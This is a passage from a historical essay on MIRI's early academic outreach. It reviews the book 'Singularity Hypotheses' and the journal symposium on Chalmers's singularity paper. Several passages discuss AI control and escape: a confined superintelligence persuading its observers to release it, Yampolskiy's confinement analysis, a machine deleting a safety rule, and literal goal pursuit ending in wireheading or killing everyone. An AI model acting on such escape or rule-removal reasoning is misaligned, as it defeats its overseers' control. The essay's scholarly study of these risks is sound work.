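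The editors invited some contributors and also circulated an open call, with abstracts due in January 2011 and essays of about 7,000 words due at the end of September. When the call appeared on LessWrong under the title *Singularity nonfiction compilation to be written*, one reader expected well-known people, mostly academics, to take the places. Another thought of offering a general introduction to the institute's view but doubted that it would fit within the 15-page limit. The limit can't have been strict, since both of Muehlhauser's chapters run to about 26 pages. The editors promised peer review, and Muehlhauser and Helm thanked anonymous reviewers for their comments.

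The editors announced in the *Singularity Hypotheses* reading list, *References* (2010), that David Chalmers's long and important article on the singularity would appear in both the book and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, but it appeared only in the journal.

*Singularity Hypotheses* has a 2012 copyright date but came out in 2013. Springer's page for the book dates the e-book to 3 April and the hardback to 13 April. Eden's university lists the overview chapter twice, once under 2012 and once under 2013.

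| Part | Chapters | By institute staff and associates | Commentaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I. Artificial superintelligence | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| II. Concerns about it | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| III. Posthuman superintelligence | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| IV. Skepticism | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 21 |

In *“Singularity Hypotheses” Published* (2013), MIRI also counted four of the 20 chapters as its own. Those four fill about a fifth of the pages. Ben Goertzel, the institute's former director of research, wrote one of the other 16 with Richard Loosemore.

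The commentaries are mostly a page or two long. Steinhart's online contents page, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, shows that many commentators also had chapters in the book or had a personal stake in the argument. Kurzweil, for example, answered a chapter that attacked his forecasts. The six sceptical chapters in Part IV drew nine commentaries, while the 13 chapters in Parts I to III drew 12. Most of the nine were by people who took the singularity seriously, including Yudkowsky and Michael Anissimov, a former institute staff member. The book did not include replies from the chapter authors.

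### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm began by setting aside the word "intelligence" because people associate it with good qualities such as honesty, and may expect a more intelligent machine to be a nicer one. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might be more moral than we are, partly because criminals tend to have lower IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm answered that this pattern might depend on human brains and societies. They instead used the term "machine superoptimizer" for a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, in many kinds of environment. A commenter on *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’* liked the term enough to give up "super intelligence".

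They then asked readers to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years. When it does, you must give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe for ever. If you have none to offer, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told. The genie is powerful enough to reach its goals by unexpected methods, and it follows instructions literally, with no common sense to fill the gaps.

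Most simple instructions then go wrong:

- If you tell the genie to maximise human pleasure, it might alter our brains so that we feel intense pleasure while lying motionless on the ground.
- If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone.
- If you tell it to satisfy people's desires, it might change the desires. Each person's wishes are inconsistent, and one person's often conflict with another's. Making everyone want only to lie quietly on the ground would solve both problems and take less work than a utopia.
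- If you give it a rule against harming humans, you have to define "harm" and "human", which brings back the earlier difficulties. If the rule is separate from the genie's goals, it becomes an obstacle. A machine might delete it, or build another machine without it.
- If you let it learn from examples of good behaviour, it might learn the wrong lesson. Muehlhauser and Helm retold a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy day, so the network learned to recognise shadows. (The story may be apocryphal, but this kind of mistake is real.)

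Philosophers have long used similar counterexamples against moral theories. A theory that gives a bad answer in one odd case does little damage in a seminar, but it would do a great deal if the genie enforced it everywhere. Muehlhauser and Helm admitted they could not show that every theory would fail. They listed more than a dozen others and invited readers to test them.

The machine's literalness is harder to defend than its power. A machine able to outwit everyone would presumably understand what its programmers had meant by "pleasure". It might still act on what they had written, because understanding an intention doesn't make a machine follow it. That answer assumes, as Muehlhauser and Helm did, that the machine has a fixed goal that somebody wrote down. They set aside emulations of human brains, machines whose only goal is to maximise a reward, and cases in which several advanced AIs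 compete. Their argument about one possible design was strong, but they did not show that people would build it.

### Why they turned to psychology

Muehlhauser and Helm wanted better evidence than intuitions about a genie, so they turned to research on how people choose. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked the men to explain their choice. Very few men noticed the swap, and those who missed it readily explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some said they liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had originally chosen looked solemn. Other studies found that the smell of fresh bread, or a bad smell too faint to notice, affected people's moral judgements or behaviour. Brain research suggested that several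 systems assign values to the same option, and that those values shift with what a person is looking at or already owns.

These findings support the claim that people can't simply write down what they value, but give less support to the claim that those values are complex. A person may be wrong about why they like a face and still have a simple taste in faces, and a complicated brain could serve a few simple goals.

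Muehlhauser and Helm hoped to avoid the problem by having the machine follow idealised preferences, as in CEV. Such a machine would not lock in today's morality. Idealising preferences could also remove contradictions, and perhaps leave values that were simpler and easier to specify. Different people's values might converge too. Muehlhauser and Helm's example was a Christian and a Muslim who both learn that their god does not exist. Many believers would object that this begs the question. Some person or machine has to decide what counts as knowing more, and Muehlhauser and Helm assumed that it included learning that there is no such god.

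They also proposed a first experiment. One system in the brain repeats whatever worked before, while another works out the likely consequences of an action. People's choices might be inconsistent because the habitual system interferes with more consistent preferences in the planning system. If neuroscientists could predict the interference, they might be able to subtract it and recover those preferences. This was the most practical idea in the chapter, though it doesn't fit easily with the rest. If consistent preferences exist, human values may be easier to describe than the earlier pages suggest. The method would also involve learning values from human choices and brain activity, although the chapter had warned shortly before that machines may learn the wrong thing from examples.

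The printed commentary, by the Barcelona philosopher Jordi Vallverdú, is at most two pages long. The legal philosopher John Danaher discussed the chapter at greater length in a blog series carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He called the genie a clever thought experiment and treated it as a version of what he called the "Doomsday Argument". A later essay on the Reducing Suffering website, *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism*, cited the chapter as one of many negative results in the field but was more hopeful. It argued that having to state values precisely enough for a machine could help people choose between ethical systems.

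### Minds unlike ours

Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox addressed the mistake Hall had made of reasoning from people to machines. They defined intelligence by the pursuit of goals, as Muehlhauser and Helm did. By that definition, a mind needs a way to choose actions that serve its goals, but it doesn't need pride, boredom, sympathy or a wish to survive for its own sake. All humans have roughly the same kind of brain, so even very different people occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds. In the abstract that MIRI reprinted, Yampolskiy and Fox called for a new approach to cognitive science and the philosophy of mind that does not take humans as its central example.

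This is a good reason not to assume that a machine will be kind, or that it will be cruel. It is a much weaker guide to what a machine will be like, because designers don't pick at random from all possible minds. An emulation would start very close to a human mind, and a program that learns from human writing, as today's language models do, may pick up a good deal from us. Yampolskiy and Fox needed a further argument about which minds people are likely to build. Nobody in the book pressed them on this. Their chapter was one of only three without a commentary, counting the editors' overview.

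Yudkowsky's chapter, "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", was a shortened version of his 2008 paper on AI as a global risk. That paper begins by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. In a 2006 draft, Yudkowsky argued that AI researchers had earned a bad name by promising to build something they did not yet understand. Making a star out of hydrogen is also hard, he wrote, but astronomers don't have a bad name for promising to do it and failing.

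Yudkowsky used old science fiction magazines to illustrate how people misjudge other minds. The magazines often showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never reasoned about whether a creature with a completely separate evolutionary history would find human women attractive, but saw the woman as attractive and imagined that the monster would too. Yudkowsky thought people made the same error when they supposed that any intelligent machine would naturally want what they wanted.

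Colin Allen, who had published a well-known book with Wendell Wallach on how to give machines morals, wrote the response. He and Wallach also commented on Steve Omohundro's chapter. Muehlhauser had wanted to reach machine ethicists like Allen, and Allen was now answering Yudkowsky by name in an academic book. However, the editors had arranged the exchange, so it doesn't show that Allen would have sought out Yudkowsky's chapter himself. Most of that chapter's text was also at least four years old.

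### The sceptics

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, had criticised Kurzweil's book in 2006. For this volume he wrote "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", which argues that progress that seems to accelerate always levels off. Growth in nature usually follows an S-curve, and the early part of an S-curve looks so much like endless doubling that anyone with only early measurements could easily choose the wrong curve. Suppose a quantity follows an S-curve that starts at 1, nearly doubles every year at first, and can never pass 100. After three years it reaches 7.5, compared with 8 for true doubling. After ten years it reaches 91, compared with 1,024.

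This is a serious objection to extending a trend until 2045, but a weaker one to the institute's case, because an S-curve can level off far above human ability as well as below it. Modis would need to say where the ceiling is. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who had popularised the idea of a technological singularity, wrote one of the two replies. Kurzweil wrote the other, which is about five pages long, unusually long for the book.

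Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti came closer to the institute's concerns in "The Slowdown Hypothesis". They were unconvinced by the usual philosophical objections to human-like AI, but they thought the recent history of AI and neuroscience pointed to slower progress rather than faster. If so, human-level AI might not arrive this century, which would weaken Muehlhauser and Salamon's first claim. Their second claim could still hold, since a machine that took 200 years to build might improve itself quickly once it existed. Yudkowsky, who wrote the reply, had distinguished accelerating change from the intelligence explosion years earlier in "The Singularity: Three Major Schools", an essay on the editors' reading list.

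Two chapters compared the singularity with religion. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) said believers rely on faith because they have neither a sound argument nor good observations. They objected to the grounds for believing in the singularity, and added in the finished chapter, which they wrote with Paul Bello, that it might still happen. They also argued that Chalmers's premise that human-level AI will eventually arrive isn't certain. Human minds might, for instance, be as powerful as an imaginary machine that can complete infinitely many steps, which no ordinary computer could match.

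That shows that the premise could be false, which Muehlhauser and Salamon had never denied, since they had claimed only a significant probability. Anissimov replied that cognitive scientists broadly accept that thinking is a kind of computation, and that there was little support for the idea of a more powerful human mind. His reply was well founded, though he relied too heavily on the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis is that an ordinary computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure, which doesn't imply that the brain works by such procedures. Vinge replied that nobody can demand proof about future technology, and that planners do better to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

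Bringsjord and his co-authors had a better complaint, that enthusiasts never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. Vinge suggested starting with a program that could pass for a person in conversation and then running it much faster. Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter gave its own definition, but the critics did not discuss it. They cited only one work by anyone from the institute, an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, four years before he helped to found it. By the time they cited it, he kept the essay in a part of his website labelled "obsolete".

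The philosopher Diane Proudfoot pointed out that the hope of living forever as software closely resembles the religious hope of an afterlife, and asked whether the software would really be you. If a computer copy is you because it has the same mental pattern, then two such copies must both be you. They must therefore be the same person as each other, even if they go on to lead separate lives, which seems absurd. In his commentary, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen agreed with most of this but called the discussion of identity "analytic nitpicking". He thought a person stays the same through continuity, so gradually replacing a body with electronics might preserve the person, while a copy made later would not.

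Proudfoot criticized Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Frank Tipler and Bostrom, but said that her argument did not refute the singularity hypothesis. Her argument has almost no bearing on whether a machine with bad goals would be dangerous. She cited a paper by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but for a point about how much detail a brain scan would have to capture.

Part IV also reprinted a 2009 report in which a panel of AI researchers doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming. The astronomer Eric Chaisson accepted that change was accelerating but thought the next leap would matter no more on a cosmic scale than many earlier ones.

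So the sceptics' criticisms mostly did not address the institute's arguments. Plebe and Perconti's chapter was relevant to its claims about timing, and the chapter by Bringsjord and his co-authors to the standard of evidence, but none of the chapters discussed here examined its claim about goals at length. This was partly because all the essays were due on the same day, so critics who wanted to answer the institute had to rely on its earlier and more scattered work. The direct criticism came in the commentaries, such as Hanson's.

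### Reviews and a second volume

The longest public assessment of individual chapters was a blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2013). The reviewer found the papers of "widely varying quality" and thought several read like cautious versions of LessWrong. The reviewer was most interested in Loosemore and Goertzel, who looked for obstacles to an intelligence explosion and found none likely to stop it. They dismissed the slowness of experiments as an obstacle, partly because companies complain about the shortage of researchers and never about how slow nature is. The reviewer replied that companies have no reason to complain about nature, since complaining wouldn't change it. Companies might also have divided their money sensibly between researchers and experiments, so that both limits now matter about equally. This would still allow a thousandfold increase in intelligence over a century,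 but it would make an explosion within days or weeks much harder to believe.

Academic reviewers seem to have paid more attention to the debate about Kurzweil than to the institute. Harold Linstone, editor of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, drafted a review for the journal. In the excerpts on the editors' blog, Singularity Hypotheses, he praised Modis's essay, said that Kurzweil's answer showed the value of the format, and found the sceptical part the most provocative. He regretted that the book neglected some other work on accelerating change. Nazaretyan's (2014) four-page review in *Minds and Machines* lists only two references, Kurzweil's bestseller and a book of his own. This is only a hint of what interested him, since a short review needs few references.

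The editors also collected endorsements, which are less informative because they could choose what to post. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter wrote that the singularity had finally become an acceptable subject for investigation. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, recommended the book but found the arguments less interesting than the fact that so many serious people cared about them. David Wood, who chaired London Futurists, admired the project but said the contributors often talked past one another. The sociologist Ted Goertzel gave it five stars on Amazon and accused many of the sceptics of attacking straw men, since no contributor had claimed to prove that a singularity would come. He was right about that, but he was hardly neutral, since he is Ben Goertzel's father and had written an article with him on when human-level AI might arrive.

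In May 2013 the editors called for essays for a second volume, *The Technological Singularity: A Pragmatic Perspective*, on the consequences of a singularity and how it might come about. Springer published a second volume in the same series in 2017, titled *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*. Victor Callaghan, James Miller, Yampolskiy and Stuart Armstrong replaced the four original editors. Miller and Yampolskiy had both written chapters for the first book. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of responses to AI risk appeared again in the 2017 volume, divided into two chapters.

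## The philosophy journal symposium on Chalmers's singularity paper

Most of the sceptics in *Singularity Hypotheses* could not have read the institute's chapters before writing their own. In a *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium, by contrast, all the contributors were given the same article to answer. Its author was David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why brain processes come with any experience at all. He was not on the institute's staff, but its people had a good deal to do with the article.

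### How Chalmers came to write it

Chalmers became interested in the intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he recalled feeling that he had thought of the idea himself, though he had probably got it from other people. He argued for it on Australian television in 1996. A year later he found the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website, along with the idea that machines might become faster and more intelligent at the same time.

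The institute later invited Chalmers to speak at its Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009, and he wrote in the first note to his article that the invitation had spurred him to think further about the subject. A press release posted by McCabe (2009), *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, gave him equal billing with Kurzweil. Yudkowsky and Salamon also spoke, and more than 800 people came, according to Orban's review in *Singularity Summit 2009*. Chalmers gave the talk again at several universities and at West Point. Shulman and Vassar commented on a draft of the article, as did the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who later wrote one of the most critical replies.

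So the institute influenced Chalmers through a website and a conference. Its academic papers seem to have mattered much less. Of Yudkowsky's work, he cited three web pages and a 2008 chapter. He referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document on the institute's website, for a fuller treatment of how to give machines good values. This fits Muehlhauser's remark in April 2011 that online work could attract attention without journals. But Chalmers was already interested when he found Yudkowsky's site, and he wrote the article partly because earlier discussion had taken place "often in non-academic forums and often in non-rigorous ways". He hoped that a more careful discussion would reach philosophers and scientists who had ignored the subject.

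### From AI to AI++

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) set out the argument in numbered steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. By "AI" he meant a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" is as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. In slightly simplified form, the steps are:

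1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ within a few centuries.

Each step holds only if there are no *defeaters*. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. Lacking that ability does not count as a defeater. If it did, the conclusion would be almost empty, since it would mean only that AI++ will arrive unless something prevents it.

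Chalmers gave two arguments for the first step. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a good enough emulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

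The second step depends on what he called an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve. Most computer programs have room for improvement, so a program that reached human level would probably soon have a better successor. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. This may be why Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reported that Chalmers had rejected emulation as the way to superintelligent AI and wanted to evolve programs in a simulation instead. In his own article he gave emulation a larger role, because fast emulated researchers might find an extendible method sooner than people would.

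The third step needs the strongest assumption, which he called the *proportionality thesis*. Under this thesis, an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, the 49th machine in the series would pass that level, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the series never gets more than about 21% above where it started.

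Chalmers thought diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. His main reply was that small differences in ability can make a large difference to what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who was not vastly more intelligent than an average person but designed a computer, which the average person does not. This is weak evidence, because it shows that talent matters at a given time but not that the fortieth machine would find improvements as large as the first one did. Thorstad's later point that good ideas become harder to find applies here.

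Some philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can grow. *The Singularity, Again*, a post on a philosophy blog, summarized comments in which Ned Block suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that would not explode. Chalmers's argument gets round this because it needs only some ability that helps a system create successors with more of that same ability, and programming might be one. Other abilities that people care about will explode too if they tend to rise with it. Chalmers admitted that this link was uncertain, and it seems more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

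Chalmers therefore distinguished *structural* obstacles, such as diminishing returns, from *correlation* obstacles, where machines become very good at programming but little else. The remaining obstacles are the defeaters, and he thought the most likely was a lack of motivation. People might choose not to build AI+ or forbid it, or the first AI+ systems might see that creating successors was against their interests.

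### His proposals for safety

Chalmers thought it would be safest to start with emulated or enhanced humans, if possible, because they would begin with roughly human values, whose faults are at least familiar. He didn't expect other researchers to wait for this, so he also considered how to give good values to machines not based on people. A machine that valued science but was indifferent to human survival would be dangerous. One with the goal of satisfying human wishes might do so by changing them, a problem Muehlhauser and Helm later illustrated with their genie. Chalmers regarded Yudkowsky's proposal for AI with provably good values as an ideal to aim for, but thought it optimistic to expect the first AI to meet it.

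Chalmers connected this to a dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that a perfectly rational being could want anything at all, while Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion", and people would have less to fear. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view, which is close to the orthogonality thesis that Bostrom published two years later, but he wasn't certain. The institute's writers had usually treated the question as settled, so his discussion of it was a useful addition.

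Chalmers also wanted to build the first systems inside a simulated world, where people could study them before letting them affect anything real. He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity" but argued that nobody could achieve it. People have to observe the machine to get any use from it, and a superintelligence that knew enough about human psychology could get its observers to let it out. He cited Yudkowsky's experiments in which one person played a confined AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. He thought that keeping information about people out of the simulation would help with early systems but not with AI++. If the simulation's inhabitants were conscious, switching it off when it went wrong might be a form of genocide, so he suggested running it more slowly instead.

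Chalmers also suggested that the first AIs should be unwilling to create successors, so that people could examine each generation before allowing the next. He mostly set aside the question of who would accept such delays. When he raised the risks at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. If they were right, going slowly would require some kind of agreement between rivals, which he did not propose.

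### The 26 replies

Awret (2012), the guest editor, wrote in his *Introduction* that he and Chalmers had agreed on the symposium at a party at the end of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had given his singularity talk. The journal received enough invited and submitted commentaries to fill two issues in 2012. The 26 articles had 28 authors, including nine philosophers, eight AI researchers, a physicist and a psychiatrist. Awret also edited a 2016 book that reprinted Chalmers's article.

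Chalmers sorted the replies by their main subject:

| Main subject | Articles | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI or a singularity will happen | 12 | Shulman and Bostrom, McDermott, Bringsjord and nine others |
| How to make it go well | 3 | Goertzel, Hanson, Yampolskiy |
| What it would be like | 3 | Hutter, Shanahan, Voorhees |
| Consciousness | 3 | Brown, Dennett, Kurzweil |
| Personal identity | 3 | Blackmore, Dainton, Corabi and Schneider |
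| Links to science fiction or theology | 2 | Broderick, Steinhart |

Only three of the 26 were mainly about safety. At least ten dealt, in whole or in part, with consciousness, personal identity, simulated worlds or *uploading* (moving a mind from a brain to a computer). These topics suited the journal, and Chalmers had encouraged them by devoting the last part of his article to whether a person could survive uploading. But they have little to do with whether a machine with bad goals would be dangerous.

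The philosopher Daniel Dennett, the most famous contributor, shifted the subject to Chalmers's views on consciousness. In an excerpt reprinted in *Chalmers’ Singularity* (2012), he praised the article's "admirably forthright and clear style", then treated it as a mystery story about why Chalmers held those views. His one concrete objection to the singularity argument was that any measure of intelligence people devised would be too centred on people. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something people care about, and added that it would be nice to see Dennett take the singularity as seriously as he had sometimes taken consciousness.

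Shanahan (2012) treated superintelligence as a philosophical puzzle. He discussed Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark about a talking lion, which we could not understand because its way of life would be too unlike ours, and suggested that AI+ would be harder still to understand. He also imagined how such beings might come to see philosophy. Chalmers noted that they ended up agreeing with Shanahan, and wrote that by the same reasoning they would surely turn out to be dualists, who hold, as Chalmers does, that consciousness is not physical.

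Shulman, who wrote his article with Bostrom, was the only member of the institute's staff among the 28 authors. Of the three authors who concentrated on safety, Goertzel and Yampolskiy had held positions at the institute, and Hanson had been arguing with Yudkowsky for years. The symposium got many academics to write about the intelligence explosion, but it did not lead anyone new to write mainly about how to survive it.

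Chalmers took the safety proposals seriously, though he wrote less about them than about consciousness and identity. Goertzel again defended his "Nanny AI" as a way to hold back other systems. Chalmers objected that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal intelligence, so somebody would probably have a more intelligent ordinary AI by the time the nanny was ready. Yampolskiy analysed how to confine an AI and argued that people should never release it. Chalmers praised the analysis but disagreed with the conclusion, because he thought somebody would probably release an AI+ eventually and it would be better if the first one released was benign.

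### Shulman and Bostrom on evolution and luck

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined Chalmers's argument that engineers should be able to produce intelligence, since evolution did. Moravec had made the same argument in 1976 by comparing intelligence to flight. Just as birds and bats showed that heavy things could fly long before people built aeroplanes, human beings show that matter can think.

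Engineers might try to copy evolution by creating a population of programs, keeping the best and varying them. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing this would take. They estimated that all living insects together have about 10²⁴ neurons, and allowed ten times as many for all animals. Simulating a billion years of evolution with that many neurons in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, they calculated, though their own figures for the simplest models seem to put the low end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest computer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and at that rate they would reach just under 10³¹ after another century.

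Engineers could skip much of what evolution did. They don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells, and much of natural selection favored traits like resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the work by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, so they doubted that the direct approach would succeed.

A less literal version of the argument is that if evolution, a blind process, found human intelligence without great difficulty, the problem can't be terribly hard, and clever engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. Shulman and Bostrom accepted that this had some appeal. But it assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, and the existence of human beings can't show that by itself, because of an *observation selection effect*. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks the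 question lives on a planet where it evolved.

How far this undermines the argument depends on how you should reason from the fact that you exist. Shulman and Bostrom compared two rules from the philosophical literature. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers.

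Suppose a million planets have life, and all civilisations are the same size. Intelligence appears on 10,000 of the planets if it is easy to evolve, and on 10 if it is hard. Before considering your own existence, you think the two possibilities are equally likely.

- If you use only the self-sampling assumption, you learn nothing from the fact that your planet produced intelligence. Every observer would find the same thing in either case, so the odds stay at 1 to 1.
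- If you add the self-indication assumption, you multiply each possibility by the number of civilisations it would contain. The odds become 10,000 to 10, or 1,000 to 1 in favour of easy evolution.

The self-indication assumption therefore saves Chalmers's argument, but almost regardless of the biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom noted that anyone who accepts it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence made extreme difficulty a trillion trillion times more probable. The assumption also makes you certain that there are infinitely many observers like you, if you previously thought this at all possible. Many people would take that as a reason to reject it, so Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that would count without it.

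They found some evidence in other animals. Humans could not have existed without intelligent ancestors, but they could have existed without intelligent octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed good memories and began to use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence on separate branches. A crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to reach a bucket of food.

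In the example, suppose that 90% of civilisations would find such animals on their planet if intelligence is easy to evolve, and 30% would if it is hard. Finding them triples the odds that it is easy, so someone who uses only the self-sampling assumption and starts at 50% should raise that probability to 75%.

That is helpful but far from conclusive. Shulman listed three explanations that remain possible in his slides on the subject, which are on MIRI's website. Human-level intelligence may be easy to evolve. There may be one very hard step between a crow's intelligence and a person's. Or the worm-like ancestor may, by luck, have had an unusually good kind of nervous system, which all its clever descendants inherited. Studying more of those descendants can't rule out this last possibility. The absence of a second human-level species also doesn't prove that the step from crow-level to human-level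 intelligence was hard, because the first such species may take over the planet before another can evolve.

The timing of evolution gives another clue. Imagine burglars who each have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. If you hear only about those who succeeded, the time they took tells you little about how hard the hardest locks were, because even a lock that normally takes a million years must have opened within the hour. But the more hard locks there were, the less time the successful burglars usually had left. With *n* hard locks, the chance that a successful burglar finished within the first fraction *f* of the hour is roughly *fⁿ*.

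The Earth may stay habitable for about 5.5 billion years, and people appeared with roughly 1.1 billion years left. If evolving intelligence takes seven hard, or very unlikely, steps, then 0.8⁷ or 21% of the planets that produce it would do so as early as Earth did. With 20 steps, only about 1% would. Earth's timing therefore makes hundreds of hard steps difficult to believe, but it doesn't limit how unlikely a single step could be, and one almost impossible step would be enough to make intelligence extremely rare. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument without destroying it. They left open whether engineers are good enough to solve a problem that evolution could solve.

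In response, Chalmers conceded that the evolutionary argument should have only a secondary role and that his case should rest mainly on brain emulation. His two reasons were selection effects and complexity, the latter raised by the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky. Chalmers also said he was fairly sympathetic to "their" self-indication assumption, although Shulman and Bostrom had not endorsed it.

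This is a clear example of a paper by one of the institute's staff affecting what an established philosopher said in print. The change concerned one argument for one premise, and Shulman had been discussing the subject with Chalmers before either article came out. But it was the sort of correction Muehlhauser hoped journals would produce.

### The critics and what Chalmers conceded

Seven of the 26 articles rejected the singularity outright, and Chalmers thought that only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail. McDermott's raised the most important issue, which is that a series of improvements can go on for ever without passing a limit if each one is much smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as a gain of at least a fixed size. That answers the objection as McDermott stated it, but defining the steps this way doesn't guarantee that a machine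 will manage the next one. Chalmers recognised that this doubt then applies to the proportionality thesis.

McDermott also argued that no method of improvement can keep working without limit. Chalmers replied that an extendible method needed only to get a little way past human intelligence, after which cleverer machines would find new methods. In a more technical form of the objection, McDermott required each improved program to quickly solve every problem of a certain size in a very hard class, which most computer scientists think no program can do. Muehlhauser and Salamon replied in their own chapter that an intelligence explosion requires only that machines become far better than people. Muehlhauser sent McDermott this reply and reported that McDermott agreed with it.

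Chalmers conceded that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible. He thought evolution was unlikely to have come close to the limits of intelligence by chance, but if it had, speed and numbers might do almost as well. A machine that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did over years on the Manhattan Project might not surpass us as far as we surpass mice, he wrote, but it would at least do so as far as we surpass dogs. This fallback argument supports worries about danger, because people could lose control to a machine that thought much faster than they did but no more deeply.

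Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that no ordinary computer can create a machine of a fundamentally more powerful class, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that AI++ doesn't need to belong to a more powerful class. If human brains work like ordinary computers, so do the brains of mice and apes, and there is a great range of intelligence between a mouse and Albert Einstein. Bringsjord had given no reason to think that Einstein was near the limit for such computers. This reply seems decisive against the argument as Chalmers reported it.

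Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and that culture also makes societies more capable, so our descendants would eventually reach AI++ without any special explosion. Chalmers answered that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce AI+ but would fall far short of the gap between a mouse and a person. He considered economic and cultural growth more powerful, but saw no reason to expect it to close such a gap within centuries.

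Hanson also compared conflict with machines to conflict between generations, as he did in his comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter. Here he added that people could protect themselves with contracts and law, much as the old pay the young to keep certain loyalties. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer much more powerful machines, or that such machines would have much reason to obey human law. He pointed to what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. Hanson's proposal would be more convincing if machines gained power slowly and depended on human institutions as they did. Even then, Chalmers argued, it would matter what the machines wanted.

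McDermott and Dennett both thought that other dangers, such as environmental catastrophe or society's dependence on the internet, deserved more attention. Chalmers answered that people can think about more than one thing. He wrote that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, it made sense for at least a hundred people to think hard about it, which would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

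Chalmers was most disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it. That may be slightly unfair to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander. According to Awret's summary, Aleksander argued that more intelligent machines might show diminishing returns in their ability to design others, which is an objection to that thesis.

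A teacher at a talk Chalmers gave in Berkeley offered the best test of the argument. If a sufficiently good teacher could train even better teachers, the same reasoning would seem to predict a "teaching explosion", which has not happened. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the human brain limits how far the process could go. Machine designers could change the machine's equivalent of a brain, so the cases may well differ, but he did not claim to have shown that they do.

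## Whether academics were drawn in

The symposium on Chalmers's article got 28 authors to write about the intelligence explosion, but most of them wrote one piece and went back to their usual subjects. Muehlhauser wanted more than that from the institute's papers. An academic can become involved in a subject to several degrees:

1. Citing the institute's work.
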